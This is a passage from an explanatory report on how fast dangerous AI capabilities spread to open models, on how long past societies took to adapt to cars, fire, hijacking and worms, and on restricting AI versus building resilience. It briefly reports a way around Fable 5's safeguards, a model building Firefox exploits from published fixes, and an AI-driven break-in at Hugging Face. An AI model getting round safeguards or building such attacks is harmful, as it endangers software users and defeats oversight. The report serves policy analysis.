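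Extending these trends far into the future is unreliable. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking company blog post, extrapolated the lags on one index to zero on that date, but cautioned that a single benchmark does not give the whole picture. When that date came, Raschka found the best open model three months behind. Tom's Hardware had reported in November that the lag might grow to nine months, as the United States tightened rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers made distillation harder. If so, government policy can change the length of a buffer while defenders are relying on it.

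### Estimating a buffer and the time left over

A planner can estimate a buffer in four steps:

1. Name the capability as something a tester could check, such as "builds a working attack from a published software flaw without expert help".
2. Find the date when a model first showed it, or when forecasters became confident that one soon would.
3. Estimate the lag until people whom nobody has vetted can use it, as a range.
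4. Subtract the time that defenders need to finish their work.

Vague wording in the first step can change the estimate by months. Fasano and colleagues asked whether a model could build complete attacks and dated the end of the buffer about five months after Mythos Preview. Barry's index averages many hacking tasks and puts the same Chinese model six to seven months behind. An operator who fears one kind of attack should use evidence about that kind, even if there is less of it.

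Take an invented water utility that wants to separate its office network from the computers that run its pumps. It needs two months to approve the money, four to buy equipment and six to install it at every site. Suppose the capability it fears first appeared in April 2026 and takes 4 to 7 months to spread. The time left over is:

**4 − 12 = −8 months, or 7 − 12 = −5 months**

If the utility starts work on the day of the announcement, it will be exposed for five to eight months after the capability becomes widely available. To finish on time, it would have had to start between August and November 2025, when only forecasts were available. Delaying open release by a month or buying the equipment in advance would each shorten the exposure by a month. In the meantime, the utility could switch off remote access to its pumps within a day or two and restore it when the work is done, though this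 would be inconvenient.

The utility should probably plan for the shorter lag. If it assumes seven months and the capability arrives in four, it will be exposed for three months longer than it expected, and its customers could lose water. If it assumes four months and the capability takes seven, it will only have rushed some purchases, which may be expensive.

### What defenders can finish in time

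Installing a software update can take days, well within a buffer of several months, but publishing the update also lets attackers study it, which can leave users much less time to install it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes for the Firefox browser and built attacks on six versions before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each. An operator who takes 30 days to install updates has no protection against such an attack during that time, however long the original buffer was. The time in the fourth step therefore runs until the fix is working on the last important machine.

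Industrial equipment takes far longer to replace. Operators often keep the controllers that run pumps and turbines in service for more than a decade, because replacing one may mean shutting down the plant. No lag measured for hacking is long enough to cover a normal replacement cycle. An operator with old controllers can still use a buffer of a few months to put barriers around them and can specify safer equipment for the next scheduled replacement. If the operator plans only to replace the controllers, several buffers will end before the work is done.

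British regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Vaccines normally take many years, and this one drew on enormous government spending and years of earlier research. Even eleven months is longer than most of the recent lags for open models, although biological capabilities may not spread at the same speed as general ones. Work that does not depend on knowing the pathogen can start before the capability appears. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment and facilities that can quickly scale up vaccine production.

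Comparing lags with lead times also helps planners decide which projects to start first. They can wait for a capability to be confirmed before starting a two-month project, but a two-year project would then finish late, so it has to start on the basis of a forecast. Its sponsors should expect some of these forecasts to be wrong.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available, including to malicious users. Defenders then have no time to prepare before the capability spreads. A developer can also know about a capability and not announce it. Raschka starts counting when a public model first reaches a given score, and notes that laboratories may have reached it earlier with private models. If a company tests a model for three months before telling anyone outside,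 a hospital cannot use those three months to prepare.

A buffer can also end without a new release. Toner worries that someone will find techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, through better instructions or software tools rather than changes to the weights. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, and believes it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined group might therefore reach a given level of skill with a model that evaluators had classed as safe.

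Benchmark results can be wrong in both directions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly. Simulated networks can make attackers look stronger than they are. AISI's simulations have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run bank, though the simulations may be fairly realistic for the many small utilities that have nobody watching at night.

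Averages also hide sudden changes. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance usually rises smoothly while capabilities may emerge abruptly. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI testing company Irregular, gives an example. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a test of long hacking operations, so a planner watching those scores would have seen no progress. Closed models began to solve parts of the test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the middle of the year.

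The method assumes that dangerous capabilities start in expensive general-purpose models that few people can build, but some may not. AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, according to Pilz and colleagues. They think similar biological design tools could play a crucial role in developing weapons. A university laboratory might be able to train such a tool on an ordinary research budget. If it published the tool with the paper describing it, the capability would be widely available on the day it first appeared.

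## How long past societies took to adapt to dangerous technologies

A buffer of a few months is very short by historical standards. Americans drove cars for more than sixty years before Congress passed national safety laws for them, and US airlines went through five years of frequent hijackings before they searched every passenger.

In the essay *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, Zaremba says that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades for electricity, but must do so within years for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adjust.

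### Cars

American road deaths are the best documented. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) lists 36 deaths in 1900, and the cumulative total had reached about 1.49 million by the end of 1965. The harm was obvious, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades people did not regard safety as the manufacturers' responsibility.

Congress acted on road safety in 1966, after deaths per mile had been rising for about five years. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a review by the CDC, the US public health agency, describes two laws that let the federal government set standards for vehicles and roads. William Haddon, the physician who ran the new safety agency, sorted causes by driver, vehicle and road, and by whether they acted before, during or after the crash. These three phases are close to avoidance, defence and remedy.

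The agency counts the result as a great achievement because deaths per 100 million miles fell from 18 in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997. *Death and injury from motor vehicle crashes* (Richter, Barach and colleagues) calls it "a public health failure, not an achievement", partly because most of that fall came before 1966. Federal figures support the paper on the timing. The rate fell about 3.2% a year between 1921 and 1966, from 24.08 to 5.50, and about 2.6% a year between 1966 and 2024, when it reached 1.19.

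Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* estimates how many people would have died without the safety measures, which a falling trend in deaths cannot show. It uses the US road safety agency's evaluations of each device. Of 1,000 drivers killed in head-on collisions in cars of 1960 design, an energy-absorbing steering column would have saved 121, a three-point seat belt another 369 and an airbag another 129. Across all crashes and devices, it estimates that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. Vehicle technology prevented less than 1% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred among car and light-truck occupants in 1966, and 56% in 2012.

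The number of lives saved each year rose most between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to more than 11,000, as states began requiring people to wear seat belts. Some drivers already had lap belts in 1960, so the most effective device existed for over twenty years before lawmakers made people use it.

Richter et al. and Kahane can both be right. Better roads and more experienced drivers probably contributed a lot to the early fall, and once those gains slowed, further progress depended more on deliberate measures. Kahane's model leaves out roads, medical care and campaigns against drunk driving, so it doesn't show the combined effect of all the measures.

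Deaths per mile can also fall while total harm grows. Between 1921 and 1966 the risk per mile fell by 77%, but Americans drove 17 times as far, so deaths nearly quadrupled. According to PBS, the death rate per person was almost the same in 1997 as in 1921. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts that year's deaths at 36,640. If people come to use a risky AI capability 17 times as often, the average harm per use has to fall by 94% to keep total harm level.

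### City fires and electric wiring

Fire was a familiar danger long before American cities were dense enough for whole districts to burn. The historian Tebeau counts hundreds of large fires before the Civil War, which destroyed property worth over $200 million in the main cities. In 1803 a group of young Philadelphia artisans used hoses to connect fire engines to the new water supply, and other cities added hydrants and volunteer companies. Alexander recounts in *The Problem of Fire and the American City* that the danger still increased in the late nineteenth century as industry and populations grew. Much of Baltimore's centre burned in 1904, and San Francisco burned two years later.

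Insurers had a financial reason to demand safer buildings because they paid for fire losses. Great fires bankrupted them in waves between 1790 and 1920, according to Baranoff's *Shaped by Risk*. But the sociologist Marc Schneiberg, quoted by the Richmond Fed, says that insurers tolerated high losses as long as they could raise premiums to match. Making someone pay for damage is therefore not enough to make them demand safety if they can pass the cost on. After the Baltimore fire, political pressure and competition made it harder to raise premiums. Insurers also founded and funded laboratories and institutes that studied risks and supported better standards, including Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

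Historians disagree about how much building rules helped reduce city fires. Chicago banned wooden buildings after its 1871 fire, while Boston introduced no construction rules after its 1872 fire. Coluccia and Squicciarini found a large increase in construction innovation in Chicago, concentrated in non-wood materials, and none in Boston. But they measured innovation and manufacturing, not how often the cities burned. Frost and Jones, who compared cities in Britain, North America and Australia, attribute the fall in fires mostly to rising incomes. They argue that richer people rebuilt in less flammable materials on larger plots, and that urban planning contributed little.

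A Boston Globe article quoted in *Fires and the market for fire fighters* (2013) reports that major fires in Boston fell from 417 in 1975 to 40 a year by 2012, and attributes the decline partly to building codes and sprinklers. *Fire protection's biggest game changers*, a page by the insurer AXA XL, cites a 49% fall in home fires and a 53% fall in home fire deaths across the US between 1977 and 2013. Deaths per fire therefore fell by only about 8%, even though smoke detectors had reached 93% of homes. Most of the fall in deaths came from having fewer fires, though some of the decline in fires may reflect alarms catching fires so early that nobody reported them.

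The United States adapted to electricity better than it did to cars. Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882, and fires, electrocutions and public alarm followed. Underwriters Laboratories started work in 1894, and the first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, fifteen years after Pearl Street opened. Most American homes still had no electricity, so the rules came before most of the wiring. By contrast, the country already had 94 million registered vehicles when Congress acted on car safety. Wiring was also easier to control, because an inspector could look at it before the builder closed the wall and an insurer could refuse to cover the building.

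### Airliner hijackings

Hijackers targeted more than 130 American flights between 1968 and 1972, and many of them wanted to go to Cuba. The airlines knew about each case within hours but resisted searching everyone, because searches cost money and might frighten customers, and most hijackings ended with the passengers unharmed. In November 1972 hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into a nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. From January 1973 the US government required airlines to screen all passengers and their hand luggage, and attempts fell from more than 25 in 1972 to one or two in 1973.

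Airline passenger screening was only part of the reason hijackings fell, because a month after it started, Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that screening and a higher chance of capture had together prevented 41 to 67 hijackings in four years. Screening cost $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking it deterred.

Airport screening worked for 28 years against hijackers who wanted transport or ransom. In September 2001, hijackers carrying small knives, which the rules allowed, used four airliners as weapons and killed nearly 3,000 people. Airlines had trained crews to cooperate with hijackers because they assumed hijackers wanted to land. That training had saved lives for decades, but it made the new kind of attack easier.

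### Dynamite and fertiliser

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Britain began licensing explosives factories, stores and sellers under an 1875 law, before Irish republicans began bombing British cities with dynamite in the 1880s. Licensing suits dynamite because few people need the explosive, and the paperwork is a manageable burden for those who do.

Fertiliser is much harder to control, because farmers buy ammonium nitrate by the tonne. In 1995 a truck bomb made mostly from it killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Congress ordered a register of buyers and sellers in 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but had not finished them a decade later. European rules are stricter but still let farmers buy it. In Norway, Anders Breivik set up a farming business to buy fertiliser for the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. Bombings are too rare, and depend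 on too many other things, for anyone to say with confidence how many the controls have prevented.

### Computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another by itself. In November 1988 a student's worm reached an estimated 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Within weeks the US government had funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies. This was one of the fastest institutional reactions in these histories, but the team could only advise computer owners, who had to install the fixes themselves and often did not. In January 2003, six months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited, the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes.

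In 2004, sixteen years after the first big worm, Microsoft turned on a firewall by default in Windows XP and pressed users to accept automatic updates. This shifted the work of securing computers from millions of owners to one company. Narayanan and Kapoor partly blame the worms of the 2000s on so many people running the same software. But this also meant that one company's update could protect them all.

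Many institutions did not update their software automatically, often because they had old equipment or wanted to test changes first. The WannaCry worm struck in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix, and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and health officials estimated that over 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

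### Synthetic opioids

Fentanyl is a painkiller about 50 times as strong as heroin, and a chemist can make it without growing poppies. Illicitly made fentanyl began to spread through the US drug supply around 2013. Synthetic opioids killed about 3,000 people in the US in 2013 and more than 70,000 in each of 2022 and 2023. From 2013 to 2023, they killed more than 400,000 people in total.

Governments tried to control the supply of fentanyl, but after China banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class in 2019, production shifted to Mexican groups that bought the chemical ingredients from China. The supply is hard to control because those ingredients have legal uses, chemists can substitute others, a year's supply for a city fits in a car, and the groups that profit do not bear the harm from the deaths.

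Deaths from synthetic opioids fell to just under 50,000 in 2024. Researchers disagree about the reasons, which may include wider use of naloxone (a medicine that reverses an overdose), better access to treatment, less potent drugs, and the deaths of many of the people most at risk. If naloxone accounts for much of the fall, reversing overdoses reduced deaths after a decade of attempts to block the supply had failed to do so.

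### What the faster cases had in common

| Technology | Time from clear harm to an effective measure | Usual harm from one event | Point of control | Who paid for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | About 50 years | A few deaths | Car factories; seat-belt laws | Mostly victims at first |
| City fires | Over a century | Up to a whole district | Building permits | Insurers, who raised premiums |
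| Electricity | About 15 years | One building | Wiring and connection | Insurers and owners |
| Hijackings | 5 years | Few deaths until 2001 | Boarding gate | Airlines |
| Dynamite | 8 years from its invention | One site | Factories and sellers | Licensed firms, in part |
| Fertiliser bombs | Decades, and incomplete | Up to hundreds of deaths | Farm suppliers, weakly | Mostly victims |
| Worms | 16 years, and incomplete | Thousands of machines | Software updates | Mostly victims |
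| Synthetic opioids | None clearly effective in 10 years | One death | None that held | Victims |

The dates are rough, since people can disagree about when a harm became clear or a measure became effective. Having a point of control distinguishes the quick cases from the slow ones better than anything else in the table. Hijackers had to pass through a gate, and dynamite came from a factory. Low harm per event doesn't predict success, since a fentanyl overdose usually kills one person and total deaths still passed 400,000. It does give people more room to learn from mistakes. The airlines could tolerate being wrong about hijackers for five years because most passengers survived.

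Quick feedback helps only if it shows who or what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute the harm after years of study. AI-assisted fraud is more like a crash, since the victim has lost money and the bank has a record, while a slow decline in the accuracy of voters' beliefs is more like social media.

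Liability has worked best on companies that endangered their own customers or workers. Narayanan and Kapoor list several American industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, in which firms competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Regulators have much less power over anonymous gangs.

A planner can check an AI threat against the same conditions. A company that runs its own model has something like a boarding gate, because every user needs an account. Once people have copied an open-weight model, that gate is gone, so the planner has to find a later point of control, such as a laboratory that sells custom DNA or a software maker that sends out updates. If none exists, the opioid case suggests starting early on remedies.

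### Zaremba's fires, and Narayanan and Kapoor's factories

Zaremba's "millennia" overstates how slowly societies adapted to fire, because the danger that building codes and hydrants address arose only when people crowded into cities. He also credits those institutions with the success, whereas Frost and Jones credit mostly wealth. His account of electricity is more convincing. It supports his view that testing bodies and standards should grow along with a technology, though he acknowledges that AI is moving much faster.

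However, two of the dangers Zaremba wants to prepare for, engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure, involve people who look for ways around safeguards. His examples of successful adaptation, which involve accidental fires and electrical faults, are therefore more useful for planning for AI accidents than for deliberate attacks, for which hijackings and opioids are closer parallels.

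Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for slow diffusion is the work of the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers to benefit from it. This is a good reason to expect hospitals and ministries to adopt AI slowly, but criminal groups don't have to redesign factories or satisfy safety regulators. Fentanyl replaced heroin in much of the US market within several years, and advanced AI hacking capabilities recently spread beyond selected defenders in about five months. If attackers adopt AI quickly, slow adoption by institutions makes things worse, because defenders get their tools last.

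Narayanan and Kapoor expect misuse, and they look to defences outside the model to stop it, such as email filters and checks on people buying dangerous materials. They also acknowledge that adoption could outpace regulators, though in 2025 they had seen no example of this in high-stakes work. Their argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse, because companies deploying AI could lose customers and licences over an accident. But cars also spread slowly, over half a century, and governments set no national standards for most of that time.

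### The technologies that nobody could have studied

A society's survival of past dangerous technologies is weak evidence of how dangerous they were, because historians can study only the dangers that their societies survived. Suppose that ten technologies each had an independent 10% chance of destroying the society that adopted them. About 35% of such societies would survive all ten (0.9^10), and their historians would report ten successes out of ten, just as they would if the risk had been zero.

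People who write about adaptation then tend to choose, from the cases that remain, those that ended well. Zaremba's list of transformative technologies is fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet. Adding fentanyl would make the record of adaptation look considerably worse. Good statistics also exist mainly for frequent, small harms such as car crashes, which societies can learn from by trial and error. Adaptation to a rare, enormous harm would leave almost no data.

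Selection can also make history look too frightening. A list of dangerous technologies leaves out those that people feared but that proved mostly harmless. For example, some early critics of railways feared that the speed would injure passengers. Someone in 1830 who predicted the danger of trains from only those feared technologies that had proved deadly would have overestimated it.

A fairer sample would include every technology that informed people considered dangerous at some date, say 1900, and follow each one regardless of outcome. This would remove the biases towards famous successes and real disasters, but not survivorship bias, because no historical sample contains a technology that ended the society keeping the records. For threats whose first failure might be irreversible, planners need evidence about how the threat itself works, such as how fast a pathogen spreads, and cannot rely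 on earlier societies having coped.

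## Deciding how much to restrict AI and how much to adapt

If the first failure could be irreversible, the obvious response is to keep the capability away from anyone who might misuse it. Writers on AI policy disagree about how long that can work and what its drawbacks would be. Some want lasting controls, some want short delays that give defenders time to prepare, and some want governments to put most of their effort into resilience.

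### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for nonproliferation, a policy of keeping dangerous AI capabilities from those who would misuse them. They expect the superpowers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Terrorists and small hostile states are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to limit what these groups can do. They give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with little expertise that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. They think a similar group guided by AI could do far more harm, especially with a self-spreading pathogen.

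Hendrycks and colleagues' case for restriction depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. An engineered disease could spread much faster than scientists could develop a cure. Utilities leave some software unpatched for years or even decades, because the equipment has to run without interruption or the software's maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technologies that favour defenders spread freely, and limit those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They consider it debatable whether to limit technologies that favour attackers but cause only local harm.

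Their controls have three parts:

- **Compute security** means knowing where advanced AI chips are, much as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that record each chip's buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres. Chips could also report their own location and stop working if someone moved them to the wrong country.
- **Information security** means protecting model weights from terrorists and from insiders who might leak them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that stopping a superpower's spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers, so they don't attempt it. They do want an international ban on publishing the weights of models with expert-level skill in virology.
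- **AI security** means safeguards on the models that the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check who their customers are. A virologist with a legitimate need could get access that an anonymous user could not.

None of these controls would be perfect, but imperfect controls can still be worth having. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) notes that the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale. He thinks the treaty still probably reduced the effect of biological weapons a great deal, partly because scientists could not admit to working on them. He also argues that stopping a technology from spreading is easier than getting rid of it afterwards. Trager was writing about autonomous weapons, and he acknowledges that their software spreads more easily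 than their hardware.

### Buying time, or building resilience

Toner agrees that AI could make terrible attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, and that one success might kill thousands or millions. But because any given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper, she expects a lasting ban to be ineffective and damaging to freedom. She would instead use short delays to build defences.

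She also sees a place for some of the controls Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Chip export rules cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want something like a delay of a year or two before open release, which is close to her own view. Her approach is not guaranteed to work, and she would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil.

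Narayanan and Kapoor would make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk. They doubt a model can prevent its own misuse, because it lacks context. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, since the harm comes from how the attacker combines it with other steps. They also think nonproliferation creates a single point of failure, because one leak or one cheaper way to train models can undo a policy that relies on keeping a capability secret. Finally, they object on principle to a state limiting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

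Narayanan and Kapoor propose four groups of measures. Governments would protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. They would build up knowledge through research funding, transparency rules and technical staff. They would also set up early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and encourage defenders to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these first three groups to help however AI develops. The fourth, which includes open model releases and spreading oversight across several regulators, is riskier because, they concede, it could make a superintelligent system, one far better than people at almost everything, harder to control. They would therefore pursue it cautiously and stay ready to change course, although a government that changes its mind about open releases can only stop future ones.

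A 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes government actions as extraordinary if they restrict people before any harm has occurred, place the burden on people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification has to be. The essay rates voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and says it could give defenders useful time. Requiring a licence for every model release would be much more extreme.

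They warn that the US government once restricted encryption software in a similar way. It controlled exports, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This history is a good argument against restricting tools that mostly protect people, but a weaker one against restricting a model that could help someone make smallpox. Hendrycks and colleagues' own test would probably have let encryption spread.

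### Why uranium is easier to control

A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can measure them before and after shipment. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. They argue that AI has no such ingredient.

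Advanced chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to control, because one company in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch supplier, and Nvidia dominates their design. Even so, smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary.

| Input | What makes it controllable | What ends the control |
|---|---|---|
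| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Scarce, and inspectors can measure them | A state learns to make its own |
| Advanced chips | Few companies can make them | Smuggling, new factories, or models that need fewer chips |
| Unreleased weights | Few copies exist, on guarded servers | Theft, publication, or another developer's equally good model |
| Access to a hosted model | Every user needs an account | Ways around the safeguards, or an open-weight equivalent |
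| Training methods | Very little, since many developers publish them | Control has mostly ended |

Control over chips could plausibly last for years, but exclusive control over a particular capability has recently lasted only months. Chip controls are therefore most useful for policies aimed at frontier AI, and much less useful for stopping a small group that has downloaded a trained model.

Horowitz and Kahn also note that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. This partly helps defenders, because a bank with a newer model may find flaws in its own systems before a criminal with an older model does. Horowitz and Kahn would rather use existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for aviation and medicines. But these bodies mostly deal with companies that want approval, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues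 worry about people who don't seek it.

### What restriction costs

The US government tried a strict control in June 2026. It had mostly left AI companies alone in 2025, but changed its approach after Anthropic showed what Claude Mythos Preview could do. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an executive order on 2 June provided for officials to screen selected models for up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Amazon then told the White House about a way around the safeguards, and on 12 June the government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

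The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and, as DW reports, Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the Free Press Journal, so it shut off both models worldwide. The government lifted the ban 18 days later. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to assess now whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such checks would mean collecting identity documents from many harmless people to exclude a few dangerous ones. The Stimson Center warns that other countries may turn to Chinese models now that they have seen the US government can cut off their access. If they do, American restrictions will cover fewer users.

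Restrictions can also stop defenders from working. In July 2026 an AI-driven attack broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To investigate, its engineers had to feed large numbers of real attack commands to an AI model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards on commercial models blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. Platformer reports that frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools.

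This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, since a company that had already verified Hugging Face as a customer could have relaxed its filters. This only works if defenders get verified before an attack.

One important advantage of restrictions over open release is that a government can reverse them. If officials wrongly hold a model back for a month, society loses a month of its benefits, but a developer who wrongly publishes the weights can't take them back. This is a good reason to wait when tests are inconclusive. The advantage disappears once someone else has published an equally capable model, because holding back another then protects nobody. Government powers can also be slow to reverse, as the encryption controls were, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each new technology would add to those powers.

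### Four questions about one capability

A government doesn't need one answer for all of AI. It can take a single capability and ask:

1. How much harm would one successful misuse cause, and could society recover from it?
2. How long would restriction delay the capability's spread to people nobody has vetted?
3. When will the defences be working?
4. How much would restriction slow defenders down, and what would other users lose?

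The answers about timing fit into one sum:

**exposed months = (time to finish defences + slowdown of defenders) − (time until spread + delay from restriction)**

If the result is below zero, the defences are ready in time and there are no exposed months. When there is a gap, restriction helps only if it delays attackers more than defenders, so delaying both by three months would not shorten the gap.

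The more harm one misuse would cause, the more it is worth spending to avoid each month of exposure. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations because estimates of AI risk are personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude. A government can avoid part of this problem by asking how much a restriction would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose a restriction costs society 2 billion. If a typical attack costs 1 billion, the restriction has to prevent two attacks to break even. If an attack would cost 1 trillion, the restriction only has to lower the chance of one by 0.2 percentage points. People can then debate whether that reduction is plausible without agreeing on an exact probability.

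The next table compares two capabilities. All of its figures are invented.

| Case | Defences finished (month) | Capability widespread (month) | Exposed months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, no restriction | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Software flaws, 3-month delay, defenders keep access | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Software flaws, 3-month delay, defenders locked out | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Pathogen, no restriction | 60 | 12 | 48 |
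| Pathogen, 24-month delay | 62 | 36 | 26 |

### Finding software flaws

For software flaws, a short delay closes the gap if defenders can still use the model. If the same delay locks defenders out and slows them by four months, the country is worse off than with no restriction.

Victims can also recover from most single attacks on software, and the tools that find flaws help owners fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders gained a great deal from them even though anyone could use them for free. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that there was a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

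Epoch AI distinguishes finding a software flaw from building an attack that exploits it. A government could restrict the use of AI for building attacks more tightly than its use for finding flaws, since most software owners benefit less from having an attack than from learning what to fix. This would not fully prevent AI-built attacks, though, because models can now build them by studying published fixes.

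The answer also depends on the kind of software. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated programs such as Chrome can be resilient, but think critical infrastructure is at a distinct disadvantage. A three-month delay makes almost no difference to a utility that will run its old controllers for years.

### Help with making a pathogen

One successful release of an engineered disease could spread around the world, and people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Defences such as vaccine factories and stockpiles of protective equipment take years to build. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so developers could verify most of them individually, and much of the defensive work doesn't require AI. Long restrictions are therefore more useful here and hinder defenders less. In the table, a 24-month delay cuts the exposure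 almost in half, to 26 months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about bioweapons is already widely available online, and that attackers would still need materials, equipment and hands-on skill. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling access to dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. These are strong proposals, partly because physical materials, like uranium, are easier to control than software. But restricting the AI may still help. If screening misses one dangerous order in ten, the risk still depends on how many people are capable of placing one.

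The 24-month delay is the weakest figure in the pathogen example because it depends on every developer able to build such a model, in any country, agreeing not to publish it. If the delay is only three months, exposure falls from 48 months to 47, and the restriction achieves almost nothing. The restriction could also fail if a small laboratory built a cheap specialised biology tool that did the same job.

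### What the disagreement depends on

When advanced AI spreads quickly, both restriction and adaptation work less well unless society has already prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan argue against nonproliferation because restriction may delay the spread by only a few months. But fast diffusion also shortens the delays Toner relies on for adaptation, and few hospitals can change much in a few months. If the lag before wide diffusion grew to several years, the controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would be more useful, and slow defensive projects could finish in time.

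How well restrictions on AI can be enforced depends largely on whether rival states would cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction out of self-preservation, and later helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons. Trager is less hopeful, because the Soviet Union rejected strict monitoring when the United Nations discussed international control of nuclear technology after 1945. He also thinks the biological and chemical weapons treaties were easier to agree on because some powerful states considered those weapons less effective than others they had.

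A ban on publishing expert virology models may be easier to agree on than a wider ban on AI, because each state could keep its own models. It would also need less intrusive monitoring, since anyone can see when a developer has published weights. But once the weights are published, it is too late to enforce the ban for that model.

Toner's approach also requires people to do the promised defensive work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many agencies to act at once and that the US government has a poor record of coordinating them. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If nobody uses the delay to build defenses, restriction only postpones the harm. That might still be better than having the harm now, but lifting the restriction would then be more dangerous.

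### Excuses for releasing early and excuses for doing nothing

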